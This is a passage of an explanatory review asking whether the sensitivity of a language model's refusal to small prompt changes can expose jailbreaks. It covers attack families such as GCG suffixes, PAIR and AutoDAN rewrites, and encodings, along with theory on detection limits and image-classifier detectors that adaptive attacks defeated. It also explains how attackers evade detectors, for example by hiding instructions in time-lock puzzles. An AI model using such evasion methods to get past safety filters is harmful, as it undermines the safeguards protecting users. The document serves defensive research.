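# Does the local sensitivity of refusal reveal adversarial prompts?

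## What refusal sensitivity is and how a detector uses it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests when an answer could help someone do harm. Adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, are written or altered to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many tools for catching these prompts examine the text for dangerous subject matter or odd wording. The detectors discussed here instead measure the local sensitivity of refusal, which is how far the model's chance of refusing moves after a small change to the prompt or to the numbers that represent it inside the model.

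The theory is that a jailbreak works only in a small, unstable region of inputs. A question about baking bread still gets an answer if a few words are misspelled, but a small change to a jailbreak should bring the refusal back. *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gave the reasoning for an older kind of system, classifiers that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Training tends to leave ordinary examples far from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a model switches from one output to another. An attacker usually stops as soon as the model gives the wrong output, so the finished attack often lies just across the boundary. In a chatbot, the relevant boundary is between refusing and complying.

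### Refusal as a probability

According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company trained its earlier production models either to comply fully or to refuse. With GPT-5, it began to reward the most helpful answer that stays within its safety rules, which may be a partial one. Counting refusals therefore requires a rule, and the simplest is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Under the stricter judging instructions in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), an answer is not a refusal if it is garbled, or if it declines but then supplies useful requested content. A phrase search would record a plain refusal in OpenAI's own example about igniting fireworks, where GPT-5 apologises and withholds the technical details but offers general guidance.

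The same model can also refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "Sorry" has a 30% chance of coming first, about three in ten answers will start with it. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token.

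To measure how much this matters, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 undisguised harmful requests to four fairly small open models and collected 20 answers per request from each model at various temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one verdict ("refuse", "partial" or "comply") across those answers. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose verdict changed across five random seeds was 5.1% at temperature zero and 23.6% at temperature one. Some verdicts still changed at temperature zero because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the AI judge. Copyright requests, where the rule itself is unclear, were by far the least stable, with 89% falling below Larsen's threshold for stability, compared with none of the self-harm requests.

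A jailbreak's success can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, changed only the system prompt, keeping each jailbreak fixed and the temperature at zero. A system prompt describing a conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. A different personality lowered another attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. Plain harmful requests failed under every system prompt. This seems to conflict with Larsen's result, but his set included copyright requests, he used temperatures up to one, and he counted a partial answer as a change of verdict.

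The quantity of interest is the refusal probability, p(x), which is the chance, over the model's random sampling, that it declines to answer prompt x in a given context. To estimate it, one sends the same prompt N times and counts the refusals. Seven refusals in ten answers give an estimate of 0.7. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024), which presents a detector that a later section examines, uses the complement, 1 − p(x), and calls it the "refusal loss". The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N), which for a true probability of 0.5 is about 0.16 with ten answers and 0.05 with a hundred. For a given N, the error is largest for prompts that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer.

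### Four kinds of prompt

An ordinary benign prompt asks for something harmless in harmless words, and its refusal probability is near zero. A well-trained model nearly always refuses a plain harmful request, meaning one written with no attempt to hide its purpose or prevent a refusal.

Borderline prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes such prompts as "lexically unsafe but semantically safe". Models differ widely in how often they refuse them. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested several models on more than 10,000 such prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 1.9% of them and Llama 2 13B refused 62.2%. Some models accepted one wording of a request and refused a close paraphrase.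 *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses "borderline" differently, as the step between "edgy but benign" and "likely harmful" on a five-step scale, so its borderline requests may not all be harmless.

*SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), gives a formal definition of adversarial prompts. An attacker transforms a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse, and the result is a successful jailbreak if the model's answer fulfils the intent of the original prompt. The absence of a refusal is not enough, since a confused answer to a scrambled prompt is neither a refusal nor a success for the attacker.

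A detector adds little on plain harmful requests, because the model already declines most of them. It needs to separate adversarial prompts from benign ones, which is hardest when the benign prompts are borderline. Both kinds can lie near the decision boundary. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, the harmful prompts that three models still answered after a corrective intervention were closer to the boundary, on average, than those the intervention led them to refuse. Harmless prompts that the models began to refuse were also closer to it than those they kept answering. A measurement that picks up only nearness to the boundary would therefore flag borderline benign prompts along with adversarial ones.

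### How attackers build adversarial prompts

Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types. Three broad families matter most for sensitivity because they differ in whether, and why, we would expect a jailbreak to be fragile.

Optimised suffixes are strings of characters, usually meaningless to a person, that a program appends to a harmful request. The best-known method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), repeatedly uses the model's gradients to find replacement tokens that make the model more likely to comply. Because the tokens are tuned in combination, changing a few of them could plausibly make the suffix fail.

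PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN produce fluent rewrites, which read like normal language. In PAIR and TAP, one language model proposes a disguised version of the request, another rates the target's answer, and the cycle repeats until the rating is high enough. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, keeping the variants that score best. These prompts tend to rely on a framing or a pretext. A framing can still work after a typo, so there is less reason to expect small edits to change whether the model refuses.

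Encoding or translating a request puts it in a form that safety training covered thinly, such as Base64 text or a language that was rare in the training data. Small character changes may well break an encoded message, but perhaps by making it unreadable, which might not produce a refusal. A translated request is ordinary text in its own language.

### Three measures of local sensitivity

An image can be changed slightly by adjusting the brightness of every pixel by a tiny amount. Text has no such small steps. Nothing lies between "cat" and "car", and changing a single letter can leave the meaning of a sentence alone or ruin it. A detector can still alter characters or words, which requires only the ability to send prompts to the model, but some of its edits will damage the request itself. Zheng and colleagues point out that finding the most revealing edit among discrete ones is also difficult.

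The other choice is to add noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. These numbers vary continuously, so changes can be arbitrarily small and slopes can be defined. This method requires access to the model's internals, and the noisy embeddings generally don't correspond to any text that a person could type.

The gradient norm is the steepest rate at which the refusal probability changes around an input. Suppose an embedding had two coordinates, and the refusal probability rose by 0.3 per unit along one and by 0.4 per unit along the other. The gradient norm would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and a step of length 0.1 in the steepest direction would raise the refusal probability by about 0.05. In practice nobody can compute this slope exactly, because the result depends on randomly sampled answers and a yes-or-no check for refusal. Hu and colleagues estimate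 it by comparing the refusal rate at the original point with the rates at nearby points reached by adding noise. Sampling error in these rates can greatly change the estimate. With ten answers at each point, one changed answer moves the refusal rate by 0.1, which shifts the estimated slope by 5 over a step of length 0.02.

Sharpness is the largest rise in a loss that can be reached within a small distance of an input. A loss is a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in a given output; a common choice is the negative logarithm of the output's probability. Take a prompt with which the model complies 90% of the time, so that the loss for compliance is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If compliance drops to 30% at the worst point nearby, the loss there is about 1.20 and the sharpness is 1.09. If it drops only to 85%, the sharpness is about 0.06. Sharpness can pick up what the gradient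 norm misses: at the very bottom of a narrow pit the slope is zero, yet the walls are close on every side. (In research on training the word usually concerns the model rather than its input. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) defines the aim there as finding weights whose worst-case loss stays low when the weights move slightly.)

Perturbation instability is how often the model's answer flips across randomly altered copies of the input. If a model complies with a prompt but refuses 14 of 20 altered copies, the instability is 0.7. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that alters characters at random. Its mathematical analysis uses a stricter, idealised definition, in which a suffix is "k-unstable" if the attack fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters change.

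A flip count can reflect randomness in the model's answers rather than sensitivity to the alterations. If the model refuses a prompt half the time, about half of the altered copies will produce refusals even if the alterations have no effect. To tell the two apart, a detector must also sample the unaltered prompt several times. This adds to the computation, which is already high because methods that compare answers across altered inputs need repeated calls to the model, as *SALLIE* (2026) notes.

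### From a measurement to a detector

Each of these measures gives a prompt a score, and a detector flags every prompt whose score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial prompts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Hu and colleagues follow a common procedure: they choose an acceptable false positive rate, such as 5%, and set the threshold so that the detector flags that share of a collection of benign prompts.

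Whether a 5% false positive rate is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% catches 80 attacks and wrongly flags 4,995 benign prompts. The choice of benign prompts used to measure the false positive rate matters just as much, because the rate on ordinary questions can be much lower than the rate on borderline ones. Developers face the same trade-off with other kinds of detector. Anthropic said the separate classifiers guarding Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, would continue to block "some benign or borderline uses out of an abundance of caution".

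To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. If three adversarial prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the adversarial prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, for an AUC of 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many adversarial prompts at the low false positive rates that a working service needs.

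All of these figures also depend on whether the attacks were designed with the detector in mind. A fixed attack is made without regard to the detector. It may come from an old collection of jailbreaks, or from a program such as GCG that optimises against the model alone. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector, to defeat both it and the model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that in research on classifiers the share of defences tested adaptively rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Testing then became less rigorous in research on language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, object that most language-model defences are tested only against known jailbreaks or generic attack programs run without modification. They make the usual security assumption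 that the attacker knows how the defence works.

The distinction matters for the theory of the unstable jailbreak. If adversarial prompts lie close to the boundary only because attackers stop there, an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to keep going until the model answers the prompt and all its neighbours. If something about defeating a refusal forces the prompt into an unstable region, the attacker can't find a stable prompt that works. The title question therefore covers both whether local sensitivity separates today's adversarial prompts from benign prompts, including borderline ones, and whether it still does so when attackers try to evade the detector.

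## What mathematics says about sensitivity and detection

Logistic regression is the simplest model of refusal in which the gradient norm has an exact formula. It represents a prompt as a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results and a constant b to get z = w·x + b. It then converts z into a probability of refusal, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The decision boundary, where p = 1/2, is the flat surface z = 0.

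The curve that turns z into p has slope p(1 − p), which makes the gradient norm |w|p(1 − p), where |w| is the length of the list of weights. The distance from x to the boundary is |z|/|w|. With |w| = 4, the formulas give these values:

| Refusal probability | Distance to the boundary | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.04 |

A jailbreak and a question about baking bread have the same gradient norm if the model refuses each 1% of the time. So does a plain harmful request that it refuses 99% of the time. The norm is highest for a prompt that the model refuses half the time, which may well be a harmless borderline one. In this mathematical model, sensitivity measures closeness to the refusal boundary and carries no information about intent.

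Sharpness and perturbation instability do no better, because here they too depend only on z, and therefore on p. A detector could still succeed if jailbreaks were usually close to the boundary and benign prompts were not. A jailbreak that the model refuses 20% of the time would have a gradient norm of 0.64, sixteen times that of the bread question. But running each prompt many times unaltered and counting the refusals would separate the two just as well.

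A real network replaces the weighted sum with a complicated function g(x), and the gradient norm becomes |∇g(x)|p(1 − p), where |∇g(x)| is the steepness of g at x. In logistic regression the steepness is the same everywhere. If jailbreaks tended to lie where g is ten times steeper, a jailbreak that the model refuses 1% of the time would score 0.4 and stand out from a benign prompt with the same refusal rate. Sensitivity can add information beyond the refusal rate only if g has a different shape around jailbreaks than around benign prompts.

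### Isolated pockets and curved boundaries

Most research on this shape concerns image classifiers and adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice but that the classifier mislabels. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, quotes the original hypothesis that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets in the data manifold", which random sampling around an ordinary image would rarely find. If jailbreaks lay in similar pockets, small regions of compliance surrounded by refusal, altered copies of a jailbreak would often fall outside its pocket and be refused, unlike altered copies of a benign prompt with the same refusal rate. Sensitivity would then help distinguish the two prompts, which is impossible under the flat model.

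Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, looked for such pockets by adding random noise to adversarial images and checking whether the wrong label survived. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and tested 100 noisy copies of each image at each noise level. Pushing the images out of the wrong class completely took considerably stronger noise than the distortion that had put them there. The pockets were therefore not tiny, although the original images were much more stable. That difference is some evidence for sensitivity as a signal, but pockets aren't needed to explain it. The program searched for the smallest distortion that would work, so its results presumably lay just past the boundary, where the flat model also predicts instability. The averages also obscure how much stability varied between images. With noise about as strong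 as the distortion, nearly every image on the largest network either kept its label in all 100 copies or lost it in all 100.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) gives more direct evidence that adversarial images don't lie in isolated regions. For each of 1,000 pairs of an ordinary image and an adversarial image with the same label, the researchers found a continuous path between the two along which the label never changed. The region of wrong answers was therefore connected to the region of ordinary members of the class, though it could still have been narrow around the adversarial image.

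The most recent measurements start from ordinary images. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. For each one they found the nearest point on the decision boundary, then the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary mostly stayed close in the directions between the chosen ones. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated. This is a problem for a sensitivity detector, because an ordinary image is also close to wrong answers in dozens of directions.

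Curvature is more promising. Fawzi and colleagues examined the boundary at the point nearest each ordinary image and found it flat in most directions. In the few directions where it curved, it curved more one way than the other. For an adversarial image just across the boundary, the curvature has the opposite sign, just as a dome seen from inside is a bowl. In two small networks, the sign of the average curvature correctly identified 94% to 97% of original images and 93% to 96% of adversarial ones. A detector using an approximation of the average curvature was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet, a larger network.

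Two inputs equally close to the boundary can therefore differ depending on which side they came from. But none of the three sensitivity measures gives the sign of the curvature. The detector also became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues made the adversarial changes two or five times larger. The signal depends on the model's training as well. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to label attacked images correctly, moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter. Training method affected the geometry much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

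### Random noise and the worst direction

The gradient norm is the slope in the steepest direction, but the random noise a detector adds almost never points that way. Let u be a random direction of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. The slope along u is the gradient norm times u's component along the gradient. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and u is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the slope along u is therefore the gradient norm divided by √d. For d = 4,096, the length of one token's embedding in Llama 3.1 8B, that is 1/64 of the gradient norm.

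For the prompt in the logistic example that the model refuses half the time, a step of length 0.1 in the steepest direction changes the refusal probability by about 0.1, while the same step in a random direction typically changes it by 0.0016. A detector that compares refusal rates before and after the random step would need about 200,000 answers at each point to make the standard error as small as the effect. Combining several directions helps slowly, because m random directions capture about √(m/d) of the gradient's length. Ten directions out of 4,096 therefore recover about 5% of it. Adding independent noise to every token of a 100-token prompt raises d to 409,600 and lowers the typical slope to 1/640.

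The same square root applies to distances. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary is flat, a d-dimensional input must move about √d times as far in a random direction as in the worst direction before its label changes. If an attacker can choose the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor is √(d/m). The result also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough relative to the distance. In four image networks, with m as low as a hundredth of d, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction.

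Noise much smaller than this will almost never cross the boundary. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance ε from the input, and a tester draws random points from a ball of radius δ around the input. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues proved in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) that the chance of any one point landing on the other side is at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 4,096 and noise ten times as large as the smallest successful attack (δ = 10ε), this chance is less than one in a billion.

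Sutton and colleagues found the same contrast, in a milder form, in real networks. They split CIFAR-10 into two-category problems, where about 90% of test images were vulnerable to an adversarial change. For each vulnerable image, they tried 2,000 random changes at each of several sizes. In the median problem, random changes up to twice as large as the adversarial one flipped the label at least once for only 0.17% of the images. At up to ten times the size, the share was 41%. That share is higher than a perfectly flat boundary would allow, either because the boundaries bend or because the attack program missed the nearest crossing.

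Large noise reveals the distance to the boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that in a linear model, the share of noisy copies that change label determines this distance exactly. The distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, μ is the share of copies that change label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and 1% of copies changing label, the boundary is 0.23 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. The image networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this relationship.

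Counting flips can therefore substitute for measuring the worst direction, but only if the noise is many times larger than the smallest change that would cause a flip. In a prompt's embeddings, noise strong enough to reach the boundary may also destroy the request. The formulas don't cover random character edits, which replace the entire embeddings of a few tokens and leave the others unchanged.

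### Detection and classification are nearly the same problem

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved a result about every detector of small changes, whatever it measures. He defines a detector as a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust around a clean input x, at distance ε, if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. A robust classifier has a harder task because it must label all of these inputs correctly.

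The theorem states that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier fails on no larger a share of inputs than the detector does. It works as follows on an input x̂ that an attacker may have altered:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input. If there is none, guess.

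To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust around x, so it accepts x and never accepts an input within ε of x with the wrong label. Suppose also that the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input, because x is within ε/2 of x̂. That input may be some other x′, also within ε/2 of x̂. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also correct.

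Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, a receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct one error by choosing the nearer valid message. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. The classifier in the theorem likewise decodes an altered input by finding an acceptable input nearby.

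The converse is also true, and the detector used to prove it is a sensitivity test. Given a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, we can build a detector that rejects an input x̂ whenever some input within ε/2 of x̂ receives a different label. Suppose an attacker starts from an input x, on which the classifier is robust, and finds an x̂ within ε of x that passes this test with the wrong label. The midpoint of x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier must give it the wrong label, because x̂ passed the test, and the correct label, because the classifier is robust around x. This is a contradiction, so no such x̂ exists.

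By this result, sensitivity provably exposes attacks when the underlying classifier already resists attacks half as large. Where it doesn't, an attacker can look for an input whose neighbours all have the same wrong label. The test also rejects every clean input within ε/2 of the boundary, which for a chatbot would include borderline prompts.

Both constructions require a search through every input in a region, which is far too slow to use. Tramèr wanted to check whether published claims were plausible. He took 14 detectors of adversarial images, converted their reported error rates into robust accuracy, and compared each figure with the accuracy of the most robust known classifier at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance where the best classifier achieved 30%. Another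 paper claimed to detect changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

Tramèr argues that implying the existence of a better classifier is a significant claim even if that classifier has unlimited time, because current robustness seems to be limited by training data rather than computation, and his construction uses no additional data. He acknowledges that this is evidence, not proof. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees, which can't be exaggerated, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at one distance, and a recent detector had 37% at twice that distance.

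### How much carries over to prompts

The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Ordinary distance between embeddings and the number of single-character edits between two texts both do. The converse also needs a midpoint, which exists for edits if ε is an even number. The theorem is harder to apply to similarity of meaning, because cosine distance, a common measure of it, violates the inequality. Two vectors at right angles have a cosine distance of 1, but a vector halfway between them is only 0.29 from each.

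Even with a proper distance, the correct label must stay the same for every input within ε. "How do I make a bomb?" is one word away from "How do I make a cake?", yet a 20-token suffix counts as a larger change than replacing either question entirely. One remedy is to keep the request fixed and count only changes to a set number of token slots after it. A detector that is robust to any filling of 20 slots would yield a slow classifier that is robust to changes in any ten of them. This covers optimised suffixes but not fluent rewrites, which change the request itself.

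The correct label for a harmful request is "refuse", and a chatbot will usually refuse a flagged prompt. If a detector is robust at distance ε around harmful requests and every flag is treated as a refusal, the model and detector together refuse every altered version within ε. This requires no search, and the distance doesn't shrink by half. For harmful requests, detecting a jailbreak and refusing it are then the same task, so there is no reason to expect detection to be fundamentally easier. Tramèr's search would matter only for a benign prompt that someone had altered until the detector flagged it, where it could recover the answer. A service that sends flagged prompts to a person or a slower model for review doesn't have to refuse them all.

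Some prompts have no clear label, including many copyright requests and those for which a partial answer is best. Tramèr's sanity check is also hard to repeat for chatbots because it relies on well-established figures for the best classifier's accuracy at a given distance, while jailbreak tests usually report the success rates of particular attack programs.

### Large changes and limited computation

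The theorem does not apply to attacks that lie far from any prompt the model would refuse, such as translations or elaborate pretexts. It also ignores computing time. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which a very robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one, under a standard cryptographic assumption. As Tramèr notes, an efficient detector for that task would imply only that a slow robust classifier exists, so his theorem does not rule one out.

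Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) later dealt with unrestricted inputs and limited computation directly in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They proved that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell adversarial prompts from benign ones. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, messages that are quick to create but take a long computation to open. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter can't detect the puzzle.

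Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also applies only to filters significantly faster than the model, and a sensitivity detector is slower because it runs the model repeatedly on every prompt. Even so, measuring refusals might not help against such an attack. A slightly altered copy would probably no longer contain a valid puzzle, and the model would treat it as the innocent prompt it appears to be. The refusal probability would be near zero for both the attack and its altered copies.

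Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask how the outcome depends on each side's resources. Their attacker may submit any input, and their defender may flag inputs. They explain that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply in this setting, partly because they compare how often the defender flags attacks and natural inputs overall, instead of requiring a correct decision on each input. For classification tasks that a model can learn, they prove that there is either a single attack that beats every defender with much less computing power than the attacker (roughly the square root), or a defence that withstands every attacker who is weaker than the defender to the same degree.

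As part of the defence in their proof, the defender compares two classifiers. If the two disagree about an input, at least one is wrong, and the defender can treat the disagreement as a warning. This works only if each input has one correct label. In tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, two different answers may both be right. A detector that reduces answers to "refuse" or "comply" avoids this problem, but only for prompts where one of the two is clearly correct.

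Gluch and colleagues also constructed a case for tasks with many valid answers, again under cryptographic assumptions, in which neither alternative exists when the gap in resources is slightly smaller. In this case, an attacker can defeat any fixed model that the defender publishes in advance, but a defender who does extra computation after receiving the input can withstand the attack. Sensitivity detectors also compute after the prompt arrives, and this result shows that such computation can help in principle. However, the successful defender performs a long cryptographic calculation and never tests altered copies of the input.

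## Image classifiers: sensitivity detectors and the attacks that defeated them

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers built several detectors of adversarial images on the theory that an adversarial example is less stable than an ordinary image. Other researchers then attacked many of these detectors with full knowledge of how they worked. Image classification differs from refusal because a classifier chooses among many labels instead of two outcomes and usually gives the same answer for the same image. But both settings raise the question of whether the instability comes from being adversarial or from how common attack programs work.

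Most of the experiments used three image sets: MNIST, which contains small grey images of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10; and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Two attacks come up repeatedly. PGD (projected gradient descent) changes an image step by step in the direction that most favours a wrong label, and keeps the total change within a set limit. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. A setting called κ controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed every other score. At κ = 0 the attack ends just past the decision boundary, and at higher values it ends further past it.

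### Dropout, blurring and voting

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven papers. Several of the detectors did not measure sensitivity. One worked on MNIST only because attacks tended to slightly brighten the pixels at the edge of the image, which are nearly always black in that dataset. Its signal disappeared on CIFAR-10.

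The detector that resisted attacks best used dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units and is normally used only in training. Feinman and colleagues, who proposed the detector, left dropout on, ran each image through the network many times and measured how much the answers varied. This measures perturbation instability by altering the network instead of the image. If F(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run, the uncertainty is the average of |F(x)|² minus the squared length of the average F(x). It is zero when all runs agree. If one run in 30 switches completely to another label, it is 0.064, which is above the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used on MNIST.

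The dropout detector flagged 75% of adversarial images from the standard C&W attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector as a single function, but the detector still caught 60%. They traced the failure to their objective. Uncertainty depends on probabilities that can vary by several orders of magnitude, so the search could not balance it against the other aims. Next, they sampled networks with different units switched off and looked for an image that all of them mislabelled. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the earlier results had overstated the detector's strength.

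The attack required larger changes to the images. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale where a pixel's full range is 1. On CIFAR-10 the average change grew about fivefold, to 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner still judged entirely imperceptible. On MNIST it grew from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people would notice. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

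Blurring, one of the ten methods, did worse. It replaced each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it, on the theory that an adversarial label depends on fine detail. This removed the wrong label from 80% of images that the C&W attack had left just past the boundary. But a fixed blur is mathematically the same as an extra first layer in the network, and when Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with that layer included, they needed no more distortion than before.

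A related detector, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's predictions for an image with its predictions for smoothed or coarsened copies. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested it in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* at a false positive rate of 10%. It flagged 74% of attacks on ImageNet and 89% on CIFAR-10 when the attacks did not try to evade it. When they also tried to keep the predictions similar across the copies, the rates fell to at most 0.2% on ImageNet and about 2% on CIFAR-10, far below the 10% rate for ordinary images.

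Also in 2017, Cao and Gong proposed region-based classification, which labels an input by a majority vote among random points near it. An adversarial image just past the decision boundary would lose the vote, because most of its neighbours still have the correct label. He and colleagues broke this defence in 2018. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a check that rejected images too far from the boundary would have stopped that attack. The attack had moved images further into the wrong region, where their neighbours also had the wrong label.

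### A test of how scores move under noise

Noise can shift a classifier's scores without changing its label, so a detector that reads the scores can pick up a weaker signal. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built such a detector. It uses logits, the raw scores that a network gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. Call the logit of class i for image x zᵢ(x), and let y be the class with the highest logit, which is the predicted label. For every other class i, the detector computes the average, over random noise δ, of

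[zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)] − [zᵢ(x) − z_y(x)].

This is how much noise raises the score of class i relative to the predicted class. On an ordinary image it should be small for every i. If an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "truck", noise should partly undo the change and raise the score of "cat" relative to "truck" more than it normally would.

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. The detector therefore standardizes the value for each pair, subtracting the average among ordinary training images and dividing by the standard deviation. It flags the image if any class exceeds the threshold set for its pair. Roth and colleagues chose the thresholds to catch as many adversarial images as possible while flagging less than 1% of ordinary ones, or 5% in some experiments. They drew 256 noisy copies for each type and strength of noise and took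 a majority vote across the types.

The results against ordinary PGD were among the best reported at the time. On a large CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught 99.1% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary ones. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6%. The class that gained most under noise was usually the original one, so the method could also correct the label. A classifier trained on these statistics raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

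Roth and colleagues also checked whether the detector was only measuring closeness to the decision boundary. Adversarial images were on average slightly further from the nearest boundary than ordinary ones (0.37 versus 0.27). They concluded that the signal came from the shape of the class regions around the image. An adversarial image appeared to sit in a narrow cone where the classifier was wrong, surrounded by the region of the true class. A sensitivity detector needs this kind of difference in shape to reveal more than the classifier's own confidence does.

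They then tried to evade their own detector. At each step of PGD they averaged the attack's objective over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong label would survive noise. No pixel value could move by more than 8 of its 255 levels (ε = 8/255). The detector still caught 71.4% of these images, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. On two smaller networks it caught 75.5% and 81.3%.

### Noise robustness and excess confidence

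Tramèr and colleagues split the statistic into two terms, which showed why that attack had failed. The term s₁ is the average of zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ), and it is large when noise often changes the label. The term s₂ is z_y(x) − zᵢ(x), the lead of the predicted class without noise. The statistic is the sum of the two, so it can be large either because noise easily changes the label or because the network was unusually confident without noise and its confidence could fall further.

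The following invented numbers show how this works. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| C&W attack | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 30 | 10 |

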